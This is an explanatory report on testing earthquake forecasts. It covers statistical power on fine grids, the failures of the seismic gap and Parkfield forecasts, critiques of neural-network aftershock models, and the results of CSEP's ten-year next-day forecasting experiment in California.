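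A global test can also lose statistical power if its map is too fine. CSEP's standard grid divides the globe into 6.48 million cells, each 0.1 degrees on a side. *Multi-Resolution Grids in Earthquake Forecasting* (Khawaja, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2023) reports that all 28,465 earthquakes of magnitude 5.15 or more in a 37-year record fell in less than 1% of these cells. *Statistical power of spatial earthquake forecast tests* (Asim, Hainzl and colleagues, 2023) calculates that on such a grid, CSEP's test of locations would need more than 32,000 earthquakes to reliably reject a forecast that earthquakes are equally likely everywhere. Collecting that many of magnitude 5.95 or more would take about 300 years.

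The test scores the actual earthquakes under a forecast, then checks whether that score is unusually low compared with scores for imaginary earthquakes drawn from the same forecast. A uniform forecast gives nearly the same score to any set of earthquakes that each fall in a separate cell, whether they line up around the Pacific or scatter at random. With millions of cells, almost every earthquake has a cell to itself, so the score hardly reflects their spatial pattern. Asim and colleagues propose cells that are small where earthquakes are common and large elsewhere. A uniform forecast then places most earthquakes in the large cells, and as few as eight real ones can be enough to reject it. Fine grids have less effect on direct comparisons of two models' log scores, which depend on the ratio of the two forecast rates at each earthquake. Smaller cells barely change that ratio.

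### Small earthquakes and old ones

Another way to get more events is to count smaller ones. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, there are about 100 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more for each one of magnitude 7 or more. If a forecast's errors were the same at both sizes, testing on the smaller earthquakes would cut the wait from 230 years to a little over two.

The locations of small earthquakes help show where moderate ones will happen. In the tests by Bayona and colleagues, the best models in California and Italy included some that relied on them. But small earthquakes seem to help less in forecasting larger ones. Mizrahi (2021), in *Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting*, improved on a standard ETAS model for California mainly by including small earthquakes, and the improvement shrank as the target magnitude rose. Han, Mizrahi and Wiemer (2024), in *The Effect of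 Data Limitations on Earthquake Forecasting Model Selection*, warn that when large earthquakes are scarce or absent, both models and tests can overfit to small ones. Such models may underestimate how many aftershocks a large earthquake triggers and the chance that an even larger one follows.

Small errors also grow when a forecaster extrapolates to larger magnitudes. If the Gutenberg–Richter slope b is 0.9 rather than 1, a forecaster who starts from the correct rate of magnitude 5 earthquakes and assumes b = 1 will underestimate the rate of magnitude 8 earthquakes by half. The law must also stop holding at some maximum magnitude, which forecasters can't determine from a short record. For *Implications of the short earthquake record for hazard assessment* (2014), Merino, Stein and colleagues generated artificial earthquake histories and sampled stretches as long as real catalogs. They found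 that the size of the largest earthquake in a catalog probably reflects the catalog's length, even if larger earthquakes are possible.

Merino and colleagues add that over a short record, hazard maps that predict little shaking tend to look the most successful, even if they would fail over a longer one. Geologists can sometimes extend the record by digging trenches across a fault and dating the layers of soil that past earthquakes broke. If all the damaging earthquakes in the example came from one fault, a trench with 1,000 years of layers should show about 10 breaks if A is right and 30 if B is right, a large enough difference to tell which is right. This assumes that every earthquake left a visible break, that two earthquakes close together in time don't look like one, and that the rate has stayed the same. The test is also weaker if the makers of A or B already used the trench to build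 their models.

Precariously balanced rocks are boulders that strong shaking would topple, so one that still stands is evidence that such shaking has not happened there since it became precarious. Geologists can estimate how long a boulder has stood from the isotopes that cosmic rays produce in exposed rock. Suppose a hazard map implies that shaking strong enough to topple a certain boulder occurs about once in 1,000 years. The chance that the boulder would survive for 10,000 years is then e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If such shaking occurs once in 10,000 years, the chance is 37%. But the boulder may have become precarious only recently, as the soil around it eroded. Geologists also can't examine the boulders that fell and broke up, and finding one survivor is less surprising if there were once thousands of them.

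Historical lists of wars, epidemics and financial crises could extend an AI system's test in a similar way, though the assumption that rates have stayed the same is harder to defend for these events than for faults.

### When 1,000 questions count as six

A large number of resolved questions can provide little evidence about a forecaster's skill if the same cause decides many of them. Suppose an AI system forecasts whether each of 1,000 companies will cut a tenth of its staff next year. The chance of a recession is 10%, and nobody can make a better forecast of it than that. Each company has a 46% chance of making the cuts in a recession and a 6% chance otherwise. The correct forecast for every company is therefore 10% (0.1 × 46% + 0.9 × 6%).

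An evaluator who treats the questions as independent will expect about 100 companies to make cuts, give or take 20. If there is no recession, only about 60 will, and the evaluator will conclude that the system overestimates the risk of cuts. If there is a recession, about 460 will, and the evaluator will conclude that the system greatly underestimates it. The system fails the test in both cases, even though its forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

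If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two questions, n questions determine an average about as precisely as this many independent ones:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example ρ is 0.16, so 1,000 questions provide about as much information as six independent ones. Adding companies hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent questions can never exceed 1/ρ. Asking about the same companies in years with different economic conditions would help much more. Even a correlation of 0.01, which an evaluator could easily overlook, makes 1,000 questions equivalent to about 91 independent ones.

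Earthquakes have the same problem, because they come in clusters. In 2012, a sequence in Emilia, in northern Italy, included 11 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, which heavily influenced a five-year test of Italian models. Each earthquake counted as a separate success or failure, though in many ways the 11 were one event. When Bayona and colleagues later ran a test that didn't include that sequence, one of the three best models from the earlier test did worse than the global model.

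### Checking the score before the test is over

Evaluators who check a score as it comes in, and can stop when the difference looks convincing, are more likely to mistake chance for skill. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters with 600 forecasts each, using a standard test with a false alarm rate of 5%. When the evaluator could also stop after 150, 300 or 450 forecasts, the rate rose to 12%. Some tests give too many false alarms even without early stopping. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) found this problem in CSEP's usual test for comparing two models.

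An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that lets an evaluator check the results at any time. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Henzi and Ziegel explain it as the payoff of a one-unit bet against the hypothesis. The evaluator starts with one unit and bets all of it on each outcome in turn, so the capital at any point is the product of the e-values so far. If the hypothesis is true, the evaluator can't expect to make money, and by *Ville's inequality* the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An evaluator who rejects the hypothesis when the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter how often they check.

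The likelihood ratio between A and B is a bet of this kind against A. An earthquake triples the capital, and a quiet year multiplies it by about 0.98. If A is right, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98, which is 1. After ten quiet years the capital is 0.82, and an earthquake in year eleven raises it to 2.4. If B is right, the capital takes about 230 years on average to reach 20, as before.

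Showing that B has the better Brier score is harder than showing that A is wrong. A would have the better expected Brier score at any true probability below 2%, so the evaluator has to bet against all of those probabilities. Under Henzi and Ziegel's formula, an earthquake multiplies the evaluator's capital by only 1.5, and a quiet year multiplies it by 0.99. If B is right, the average wait is about 1,350 years.

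The same method can test one forecaster's calibration without a rival. Arnold and colleagues developed such tests in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021). Grob, Daniele and Ziegel applied them to inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026). One family of models was overconfident. Its clearest failures came during the financial crisis for US inflation, and when prices surged after the pandemic for the euro area. Tests on the whole period often missed such episodes, partly because forecasts that are too low in some years and too high in others can look calibrated overall.

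The freedom to look early reduces statistical power, and the loss grows with the horizon. If a system issues a ten-year forecast every year, nine earlier forecasts are still open when it issues a new one, so the evaluator can't yet reinvest the winnings from them. Arnold and colleagues' method divides the forecasts into ten streams, each with one forecast per decade, and averages the capital across the streams. Ville's inequality doesn't apply directly to that average. Grob and colleagues describe a correction that uses the highest capital each stream has reached so far and raises the threshold by a factor of e × ln(h), where h is the number of streams. With ten streams, the average of those highest values has to reach about 125 instead of 20, and each stream provides only ten bets a century.

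## Why have methods that fitted past earthquakes failed on later ones?

Testing a forecast on future earthquakes can take decades, so researchers usually start with earthquakes that have already happened. Many methods have fitted those well and then failed on later ones, mostly because their makers used the same few earthquakes both to design the method and to judge it. Researchers may change the rules after seeing which events don't fit, or use so many adjustable numbers to fit a few events that the method could match almost any pattern. They may not define success clearly. They may also choose a weak *reference model*, the simple forecast that a new one must beat to show skill.

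### Seismic gaps

According to the *seismic gap hypothesis*, a large earthquake relieves the stress on its stretch of fault, so another is unlikely there until the stress builds up again. The stretches that have gone longest without a large earthquake, called gaps, should therefore be the most dangerous. The idea seemed to follow from plate tectonics, since plates move steadily and a stretch that hasn't slipped must eventually do so. In 1979, McCann and colleagues applied it to 125 zones around the Pacific. Their map showed the zones with the highest potential for a large earthquake in red, the next highest in orange and the lowest in green.

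*Seismic Gap Hypothesis* (Kagan and Jackson, 1991) compared the map with the more than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more that struck over the next ten years. Places with recent earthquakes were more dangerous than usual, while the gaps stayed relatively quiet. Nishenko and Sykes, two of the map's makers, replied that the forecast was for earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more.

Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*, point out that the 1979 paper clearly specified magnitude 7, but they tested the hypothesis at both 7 and 7.5. It failed at both on 20 years of data. Earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more had struck about 48% of the orange and green zones, but only four or five of the 17 red ones, depending on the catalog. If the red zones had been 1.5 times as likely to be struck as the others, the chance of five or fewer would have been about 1 in 3,000. At magnitude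 7.5, the corresponding chance was 1 in 50.

Nishenko had meanwhile published a more precise version, which gave the probability of a *characteristic earthquake*, meaning one of the size thought typical of a zone, in each of about 100 zones within 5, 10 and 20 years from the start of 1989. Kagan and Jackson (1995), in *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, found that his probabilities implied earthquakes in 9.2 zones in the first five years, but only two zones had one. Rong and colleagues found that after ten years the forecast total was 17.5 and the actual total was five. Their reference model, which assumed constant rates based on where earthquakes had occurred from 1977 through 1988, gave 3.3.

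Kagan and Jackson trace the excess to three choices. Nishenko chose some zones because they had had two or more earthquakes in previous centuries. He calculated the average interval between earthquakes without counting the quiet time before the first or after the last. He also assumed that characteristic earthquakes accounted for all the slip in a zone, although smaller and larger ones account for much of it.

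A simple calculation shows how much the first two choices can matter. Suppose earthquakes strike every zone at random, once a century on average, and the historical record covers 150 years. About 44% of the zones will have had at least two earthquakes. A forecaster who keeps only those zones, and measures only the time between their earthquakes, will find an average interval of about 43 years instead of 100. The resulting forecast will fit the historical record but predict earthquakes at more than twice the true rate.

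Nishenko's forecast also didn't make clear how close to the characteristic magnitude an earthquake had to be to count. When Rong and colleagues lowered the threshold by half a magnitude unit, seven or eight more earthquakes qualified, and the total number forecast was no longer clearly wrong. But the forecast still did worse than the reference model. Someone defending it could have chosen the lower threshold and reported only the total.

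These results had little effect on other researchers. Rong and colleagues found at least 99 papers published between 1995 and May 2003 that mentioned seismic gaps in their abstracts or keywords. Most accepted the hypothesis without discussing its failure around the Pacific.

### The Parkfield earthquake

Parkfield is a small town on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near it in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. They also seemed alike. The 1934 and 1966 main shocks had the same epicenter and magnitude, and each followed a magnitude 5.1 foreshock by 17 minutes.

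Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, numbered six past Parkfield earthquakes in order, fitted a straight line to their dates and extended it to a seventh. The line put the next earthquake in January 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2 years either way, so they expected it before 1993. This was the first earthquake prediction the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*. Scientists installed a dense network of instruments to record it.

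Bakun and Lindh left the 1934 earthquake out of the fit. It came about a decade too early for the pattern, and they suggested that a strong foreshock had set it off before the fault was fully loaded. Their model allowed earthquakes to come early but not late. They still counted the 1934 earthquake in the sequence, so 1966 remained number 6. The same straight-line fit to all six dates predicts the next earthquake in 1983, with a 95% interval of about 17 years either way. Omitting one date therefore cut the margin of error by about two thirds.

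In an endnote, Bakun and Lindh conceded that the interval meant little with so few data. A line fitted to five dates leaves only three degrees of freedom, the five dates minus the two numbers that define the line. In the same endnote, they gave two lower probabilities, one from another method and one that assumed earthquakes strike at random at a constant rate. In *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (1991), Savage proposed a figure that didn't depend on a special explanation for 1934.

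| Basis of the forecast | Probability of an earthquake between 1985 and 1993 |
|---|---|
| Straight line through five dates | 95% |
| Bakun and Lindh's other method | 67% |
| Savage's less contrived forecast | 60%, give or take 20 points |
| Constant rate of one per 21.9 years | 31% |

*The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (Savage, 1993) found another error. The 95% interval ran from late 1982 to early 1993, but in 1985 everyone already knew that the earthquake hadn't happened in the first part of it. A one-sided interval would have been more appropriate, and would have ended in October 1991. With three weeks left before the deadline, the Los Angeles Times' *Odds of Quake Put Too High, 3 Scientists Say* (1992) reported that researchers in Santa Cruz thought six past earthquakes were too few to support such a strong forecast of the seventh.

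The deadline passed without an earthquake. That outcome was about 14 times as probable under the constant rate (69%) as under the forecast (5%), so it was substantial evidence for the constant rate. It alone didn't prove the forecast wrong, since an event with a 95% chance fails to happen one time in 20.

A magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck Parkfield on September 28, 2004. It broke the fault in the opposite direction from the one expected and had no foreshock like those of 1934 and 1966, according to CISN, California's seismic network. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, reject counting it as a late success because a simple reference model would also have led people to expect such an earthquake. At the constant rate in the table, the chance of at least one between the start of 1985 and September 2004 was 59%. They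 add that the original prediction was too vague in several respects, and that later versions of the characteristic earthquake model have more adjustable parameters, which makes them harder to prove wrong.

### 13,451 parameters against two

In 2018, DeVries and colleagues at Harvard and Google published a neural network that forecast where aftershocks would occur. They used data from 199 large earthquakes worldwide and divided the area around each into cells, about 131,000 in all. The network used the changes in stress that the main shock caused in a cell to calculate the probability that the cell would have at least one aftershock.

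The network's *AUC* was 0.85, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen cell with aftershocks above a randomly chosen cell without them 85% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5. The Coulomb failure criterion, the main physical explanation of how one earthquake triggers others, scored 0.58. News organizations covered the result widely, and *Nature* itself wrote in a headline that artificial intelligence "nails" predictions of aftershocks.

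Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, describe how they matched it. The network had six hidden layers and 13,451 adjustable parameters. They got the same AUC from a *logistic regression*, which is equivalent to a single artificial neuron. It used one measure of stress and needed only two parameters, a weight and a constant. They also did about as well without calculating stress at all, using this formula:

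probability of an aftershock = 1/(1 + c × rᵃ × d⁻ᵇ)

Here r is the cell's distance from the part of the fault that broke, d is the average distance the fault slipped, and a, b and c are positive numbers fitted to the data. The probability falls with distance and rises with slip, as seismologists already knew.

The network could learn little more than this because DeVries and colleagues had removed the signs from the stress changes. Its 12 inputs were the absolute values of six stress components and the negatives of those values. Without the signs, the forecasts spread in all directions from the fault. The Coulomb criterion distinguishes places where stress rises from places where it falls, so it gives a more complicated map. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, suspects that the criterion would also score about 0.85 if the calculation assumed that the main shock had relieved all the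 stress in the region, though he calls this speculation.

DeVries and her coauthor Brendan Meade told critics that their goal was to gain insight into aftershock patterns (Synced, 2019). According to their abstract, quoted by Harvard FAS Research Computing, each of three simple stress measures explains more than 98% of the variation in the network's forecasts. This is a reasonable defense of the physics, but it weakens the case for the network as a forecaster, because the network should have been compared with a simple measure that reproduces almost all of its output.

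This case differs from Parkfield because the network didn't fail on later earthquakes. It scored well, but the comparison made it look like a breakthrough when a much simpler model could match its score.

Weak comparisons were common in this field. Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 articles on neural networks for earthquake prediction and found that nearly all reported success, but only 47% compared the network with any reference model. Most of those comparisons were with other machine-learning methods, and only 22% were with a simple statistical model, such as one in which earthquakes strike at random at a constant rate. Even that model is easy to beat, because real earthquakes cluster.

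Many of the test sets were also tiny. One much-cited network had a perfect score of 1.0 for earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, but its test set contained only two such earthquakes. The score was the share of earthquakes the network predicted minus the share of quiet cases in which it gave a false alarm. Mignan and Broccardo calculated the same score for a simple model based on the Gutenberg–Richter law, using simulated earthquakes in batches of ten. For large earthquakes, the results ranged by chance from −0.4 to 1.0.

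A small change can be enough to fix a weak reference model. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), a neural network beat a linear model at forecasting weekly earthquake counts in each cell of a map. The advantage disappeared once the linear model had a separate constant for each cell, which let it learn that some places have more earthquakes than others.

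### Five neural networks against ETAS

ETAS, in which every earthquake raises the rate of later ones nearby, is a much stronger reference model. A *neural point process* also models how past events affect the timing and location of later ones, but it learns these effects with a neural network. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) compared ETAS with five neural point processes whose developers had all reported good results on earthquakes.

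Those earlier results came from a flawed benchmark. It divided Japanese earthquakes from 1990 to 2020 into month-long segments and assigned them alternately to training and testing. A network could therefore be trained on an earthquake's aftershocks and then tested on the month of the earthquake itself. This is *leakage*, in which the forecaster receives information from after the forecast date. The benchmark also left out November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, although it included the magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011, the largest ever recorded in Japan. And it didn't compare the networks with a version of ETAS that forecasts both time and place.

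Stockman and colleagues used California earthquakes from 1971 to 2021 and always tested models on later years than those used for training. Their statewide catalog has about 79,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more for training and validation, and 23,000 from 2007 to early 2020 for testing. Other catalogs cover Southern California or single fault zones, some with earthquakes as small as magnitude 0.6, in case small events contain information that only a flexible model can use.

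Three of the networks give a probability for each observed earthquake, so Stockman and colleagues could compare them with ETAS by log score. ETAS forecast locations better than all three on every catalog. The networks forecast timing about as well as ETAS, and occasionally slightly better. They did best in quiet periods, when ETAS assumes a constant background rate, and worst after large earthquakes, when people most need forecasts.

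The other two networks, DSTPP and SMASH, can only simulate earthquakes, so Stockman and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each day and checked whether the actual number of earthquakes fell within the simulations' plausible range. A perfect model should pass on about 95% of days. On the statewide catalog, ETAS passed on 85%, SMASH on 72% and DSTPP on 70%. On the Southern California catalog, DSTPP never passed.

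Stockman and colleagues also checked calibration over the whole test period. If a model is calibrated, the actual number of earthquakes should fall in the lowest tenth of its simulations on about a tenth of days, and likewise for every other tenth. By this measure, DSTPP forecast the number of earthquakes better than ETAS on three of the five catalogs. ETAS did better on the other two and was generally better on location.

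None of the five networks used earthquake magnitudes, which probably explains much of their poor performance after large earthquakes. The comparison is therefore evidence only against these networks, not machine learning in general. Stockman and colleagues mention two neural models from 2023, one of which includes magnitudes, that moderately outperformed ETAS on past catalogs. But those models forecast only when earthquakes would occur, and they were compared with a version of ETAS that did the same.

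### What tests on the past are good for

Tests on past earthquakes are still useful, especially for rejecting methods. Hindsight usually makes a method look better than it is, so if it does badly anyway, researchers can drop it without waiting for new earthquakes. Mignan and Broccardo showed without any new earthquakes that a deep network was unnecessary. Seismologists had to wait ten years to test the 1979 map of seismic gaps, but Kagan and Jackson later found similar evidence in an existing catalog. Among pairs of nearby earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more from 1976 to 1998, the most common interval between the two was close to zero. If a large earthquake made its surroundings safe for decades, such short intervals should have been rare.

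Past data also include large earthquakes that a short live test could miss. A five-year test in Japan that ended in December 2010 would have missed the magnitude 9 earthquake that struck ten weeks later, so it would have given no information about how models perform on an earthquake of that size. A retrospective test can include that earthquake, along with large ones from other decades and countries.

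Schoenberg and Schorlemmer call overfitting and results that others can't reproduce enormous problems in research that tests models on past earthquakes. They value live tests because forecasters can't adjust their models to earthquakes that haven't happened yet, though they admit that a model can also do well by luck for five years in a live test.

### Replaying ten years in California

A pseudo-prospective test removes some of the bias by replaying the past one step at a time. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that combines ETAS with a long-term model of California's faults. For every day from August 1, 2008 to August 31, 2018, the model received only the earthquakes from before that day and simulated the next 24 hours 100,000 times. The test covered more than 3,600 days,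 a period that included the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake of 2010 and its aftershocks.

The forecast numbers generally agreed with what happened, even after the 2010 earthquake. The model had more trouble with *swarms*, clusters of earthquakes without a clear main shock. *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts* (Serafini, Werner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the work, singles out a 2014 swarm near Sheldon, in northwest Nevada. The evaluation compared the model with 27 others that had made next-day forecasts in live CSEP tests between 2007 and 2018. UCERF3-ETAS did better in most periods, but during swarms it did no better, and sometimes worse, than models that relied less on fixed formulas.

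The comparison wasn't quite equal. The 27 older models made their forecasts before the earthquakes happened, but UCERF3-ETAS came out in 2017, near the end of the test period, so its designers could have known about most of the earthquakes when they chose its formulas and parameters. The replay kept later earthquakes out of each day's input, but knowledge of them could still have influenced the model's design. This problem is worse for a language model, whose training data may include the outcomes.

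Replays can also give a model better data than it would have had at the time. Seismic networks miss many small aftershocks in the hours after a large earthquake, and analysts add some of them to the catalog later. A replay that uses the finished catalog is therefore an easier test than live forecasting.

Researchers can also run a replay as often as they like. If they try 20 useless variants of a model, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing to beat the reference model, the chance that at least one appears to beat it is 64%. Readers who see only that variant can't tell how many others failed. They can reduce the risk of being misled by asking researchers to report every variant they tried, or to choose one variant using data from early years and test it once on later years.

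The evidence that UCERF3-ETAS struggles with swarms is stronger than the evidence that it beats the older models, because its makers' knowledge of the test period could have made the model look better than it is but probably didn't make it look worse.

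## How do earthquake forecast testing centers work, and what have they found?

An earthquake forecast testing center runs models built by other people and scores their forecasts against later earthquakes. Once a test begins, a model's author can't adjust the model, choose which earthquakes count or redefine success. The freedom to do these things helped make seismic gap forecasts and the Parkfield forecast fit past earthquakes better than they predicted later ones.

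The design came out of an experiment in California. In 2000, seismologists formed the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models working group (RELM), with support from the Southern California Earthquake Center and the US Geological Survey, to improve the models behind the state's hazard maps. *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California* (Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer, 2017) describes 19 forecasts that the group's members made of where earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more would strike from 2006 through 2010. Thirteen covered only main shocks and six included aftershocks. All 19 were final before the test began. RELM tested many models under the same rules, whereas earlier experiments had only compared one model with a null hypothesis.

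The model by Helmstetter and colleagues did best. It assumes that larger earthquakes will strike where small ones have been frequent, so it takes every earthquake of magnitude 2 or more since 1981 and spreads that earthquake's contribution to the forecast over the surrounding area.

RELM had also designed a testing center, which its successor, CSEP, built. Daily forecasts for California began there in August 2007. A New Zealand center followed in 2008. CSEP launched its Italian experiment on August 1, 2009 (Werner, Zechar and colleagues, *Retrospective evaluation of the five-year and ten-year CSEP-Italy earthquake forecasts*). A center in Japan started in November 2009, and modelers sent it 91 forecasts for three regions and for periods from one day to three years.

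### One experiment, step by step

The best-documented experiment produced a new forecast for California every day. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) explains how it ran.

Participants first agreed on the region and the form of a forecast. The region was California plus a margin of about one degree, because earthquakes just outside the state can also shake it. A grid divided this area into 7,682 cells, each 0.1 degrees on a side. Every cell had 51 magnitude bins, starting with 3.95 to 4.05 and ending with everything above 8.95. A forecast was therefore a list of 391,782 numbers, each the expected number of earthquakes in one magnitude bin of one cell over the next 24 hours.

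The organizers also named an official earthquake catalog in advance, the US government's ComCat. This matters because catalogs disagree. In the test of the 1979 map of seismic gaps, the number of red zones with a large earthquake depended on the catalog. CSEP's centers keep the original data from each experiment, so a later revision of the catalog can't change the result and anyone can repeat the test.

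Nine research groups from five countries then submitted computer code instead of finished forecasts. The center's staff checked that the code gave the same forecasts on their machine as on the groups' own. They ran it on a second machine for weeks or months to test its stability, then moved it to a third, which produced the forecasts used in the test. Each forecast started at midnight, Greenwich time, and used only data on earthquakes before then. The groups took no part in this process. Their models could respond to new earthquakes, but kept the parameters they were submitted with.

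### The number, spatial and magnitude tests

CSEP's *number test* asks whether a model forecast about the right number of earthquakes. Let Λ be the sum of all the rates in the forecast. If earthquakes were independent, the probability of exactly n of them would follow the Poisson distribution:

P(n) = Λⁿ e^(−Λ) / n!

A model fails if the actual number of earthquakes is in the lowest or highest 2.5% of this distribution. For example, a model that expects eight earthquakes in a year passes if there are between three and 14. Fourteen is within the limit because the chance of 14 or more is 3.4%, but the chance of 15 or more is only 1.7%, so the model fails if there are 15.

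But earthquakes cluster, so their numbers vary more from year to year than this formula allows. CSEP therefore also uses the *negative binomial distribution*, which has a second parameter for the variance:

P(n) = Γ(τ + n) / (Γ(τ) n!) × ν^τ (1 − ν)ⁿ

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The mean is τ(1 − ν)/ν and the variance is the mean divided by ν. Testers take the mean from the forecast and the variance from past periods of the same length. If the variance in the example is 24 instead of 8 (τ = 4 and ν = 1/3), the model passes if 1 to 20 earthquakes occur. The wider range is more realistic, but it lets worse forecasts pass.

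The *spatial test* ignores the total and looks only at where the earthquakes struck. Testers add up the forecast over all magnitudes and rescale it so that the total matches what happened. In the newer version of the test, the score is:

Σ [cᵢ ln(1 − e^(−λᵢ)) − (1 − cᵢ) λᵢ]

where λᵢ is the rescaled rate in cell i, and cᵢ is 1 if the cell had at least one earthquake and 0 if it had none. The model fails if 5% or fewer of 10,000 imaginary catalogs drawn from its forecast score below the real one.

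An older version of the score counts every earthquake in a cell separately, so a single cluster can decide the result. If a model forecasts 0.0025 earthquakes in a cell and three occur, the older version adds 3 ln 0.0025 − ln 6, or about −20, to the score. The newer one adds ln 0.0025, or about −6. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) reports roughly these scores for the Helmstetter model in one cell near Hawthorne, Nevada, where three earthquakes struck on the same day in 2016.

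For the *magnitude test*, testers add up the forecast over all cells instead, and rescale it to the actual number of earthquakes. The score is Σ [nₘ ln λₘ − λₘ − ln(nₘ!)], where λₘ is the rescaled forecast for magnitude bin m and nₘ is the number of earthquakes in it. They again compare this score with those of imaginary catalogs. Nearly every model uses some form of the Gutenberg–Richter law and therefore passes, so Bayona and colleagues called the results uninformative and left the test out of their 2022 paper.

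### Information gain per earthquake

A model can pass all three tests and still be worse than a rival that also passes. To compare two models directly, CSEP calculates the *information gain per earthquake* of model A over model B:

G = (1/N) Σ ln(λ_A / λ_B) − (Λ_A − Λ_B)/N

The sum runs over the N earthquakes that occurred, and λ_A and λ_B are the rates the two models forecast for the bin where each earthquake fell. Λ_A and Λ_B are the total numbers of earthquakes the models forecast. If the totals are equal and A's rate is twice B's at every earthquake, G is ln 2, or 0.69. Raising *e* to the power G gives the *probability gain*, which is 2 here.

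The second part of the formula keeps a model from winning by inflating its rates. Suppose B forecasts the correct total number of earthquakes and A doubles all of B's rates. A gains 0.69 from the first part and loses 1 from the second, so it scores 0.31 lower than B.

The formula compares the two models' log scores, treating the counts as Poisson. This assumption does less harm here than in the number test. Brehmer and colleagues point out that the correct expected number still scores best on average when the counts follow some other distribution. The score also avoids the bias of the improper gambling score that CSEP used for some comparisons. The confidence interval around a gain is harder to trust, because earthquakes in the same cluster are not independent evidence.

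### Eleven years of next-day forecasts in California

Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) evaluated the whole next-day experiment in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*. Between August 2007 and August 2018, 27 models produced 51,625 forecasts, and 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more occurred. Six of the models forecast only earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, and the main results are for the other 21.

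| Test | Models that passed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Number, Poisson | 2 |
| Number, negative binomial | 20 |
| Locations | 15 |
| Magnitudes, CSEP's test | 21 |
| Magnitudes, a second test | 20 |

According to the paper's abstract, about 95% of the models agreed with the observed number of earthquakes, compared with about a quarter in the preprint. The published figure depends on the negative binomial distribution. For example, one version of ETAS forecast 678 earthquakes over the 11 years, and 579 occurred. That is outside the Poisson range of roughly 627 to 729, so the model fails the Poisson test but passes the negative binomial one. A model that overestimated the number of earthquakes by about 44% also passed the negative binomial test. A more informative result is that nine of the 21 models came within 20% of the actual number, which is impressive for programs that ran for years without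 retuning.

The location results are stronger evidence, because the models disagree more about where earthquakes will happen. For each day with an earthquake, Bayona and colleagues calculated the share of imaginary catalogs that scored below the real one. If a model is calibrated, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many days. The results for 15 models were consistent with an even spread. Many low shares meant that a model had concentrated its forecast in too few places, as STEP tended to do. Many high shares meant that a model had spread its forecast too widely, as the ETAS version with 678 expected earthquakes did.

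We can learn little from the magnitude results, for the reason given above. The only model that failed was a version of STEP that forecast more earthquakes between magnitude 6 and 7 than the usual law predicts. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more struck its region while it was running.

Every forecast was too low on the days when the largest sequences began: the magnitude 6.5 Ferndale and magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquakes of 2010, the Brawley swarm of 2012 and the magnitude 6.8 Mendocino earthquake of 2014. The models issued their forecasts at midnight, so they couldn't include the aftershocks of an earthquake later that day. After El Mayor–Cucapah, the forecasts stayed too low for the first two days. In the two weeks after the other three sequences began, over 80% of the models agreed with the daily counts. The models did equally well in a quiet fortnight in January 2018, but their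 ranges then ran from zero to one earthquake a day, so a forecaster who expected almost nothing would also have passed.

The gain from daily updating depended heavily on which earthquakes occurred. The next table compares the best daily model in each period with the Helmstetter model, whose rates never change. To limit the influence of earthquake clusters, Bayona and colleagues measured the gain per cell with at least one earthquake.

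| Period | Earthquakes | Best gain | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 to January 2009 | 69 | 1.25 | |
| January 2009 to September 2010 | 214 | 5.85 | Ferndale, El Mayor–Cucapah |
| September 2010 to July 2012 | 81 | 2.12 | |
| July to October 2012 | 27 | 0.81 | Brawley swarm |
| January 2013 to July 2016 | 131 | 4.16 | Mendocino, South Napa |
| October 2016 to August 2018 | 38 | 1.91 | |

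(The 2.12 belongs to a version of STEP that covered a smaller region, with 72 of the 81 earthquakes.)

A gain of 5.85 means that the daily model gave about 350 times as much probability to what happened during a period with two big aftershock sequences. During the Brawley swarm, the best gain was small enough to be due to chance, so a model with fixed rates did about as well as models that updated every night.

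Newer models generally beat older ones after 2013. The clearest comparison is between two versions of ETAS that differed only in how widely they smoothed the locations of past earthquakes. The version with less smoothing did significantly better over three and a half years. The test therefore showed that reducing the smoothing helped, whereas comparing two unrelated models can't isolate the effect of a single ingredient.

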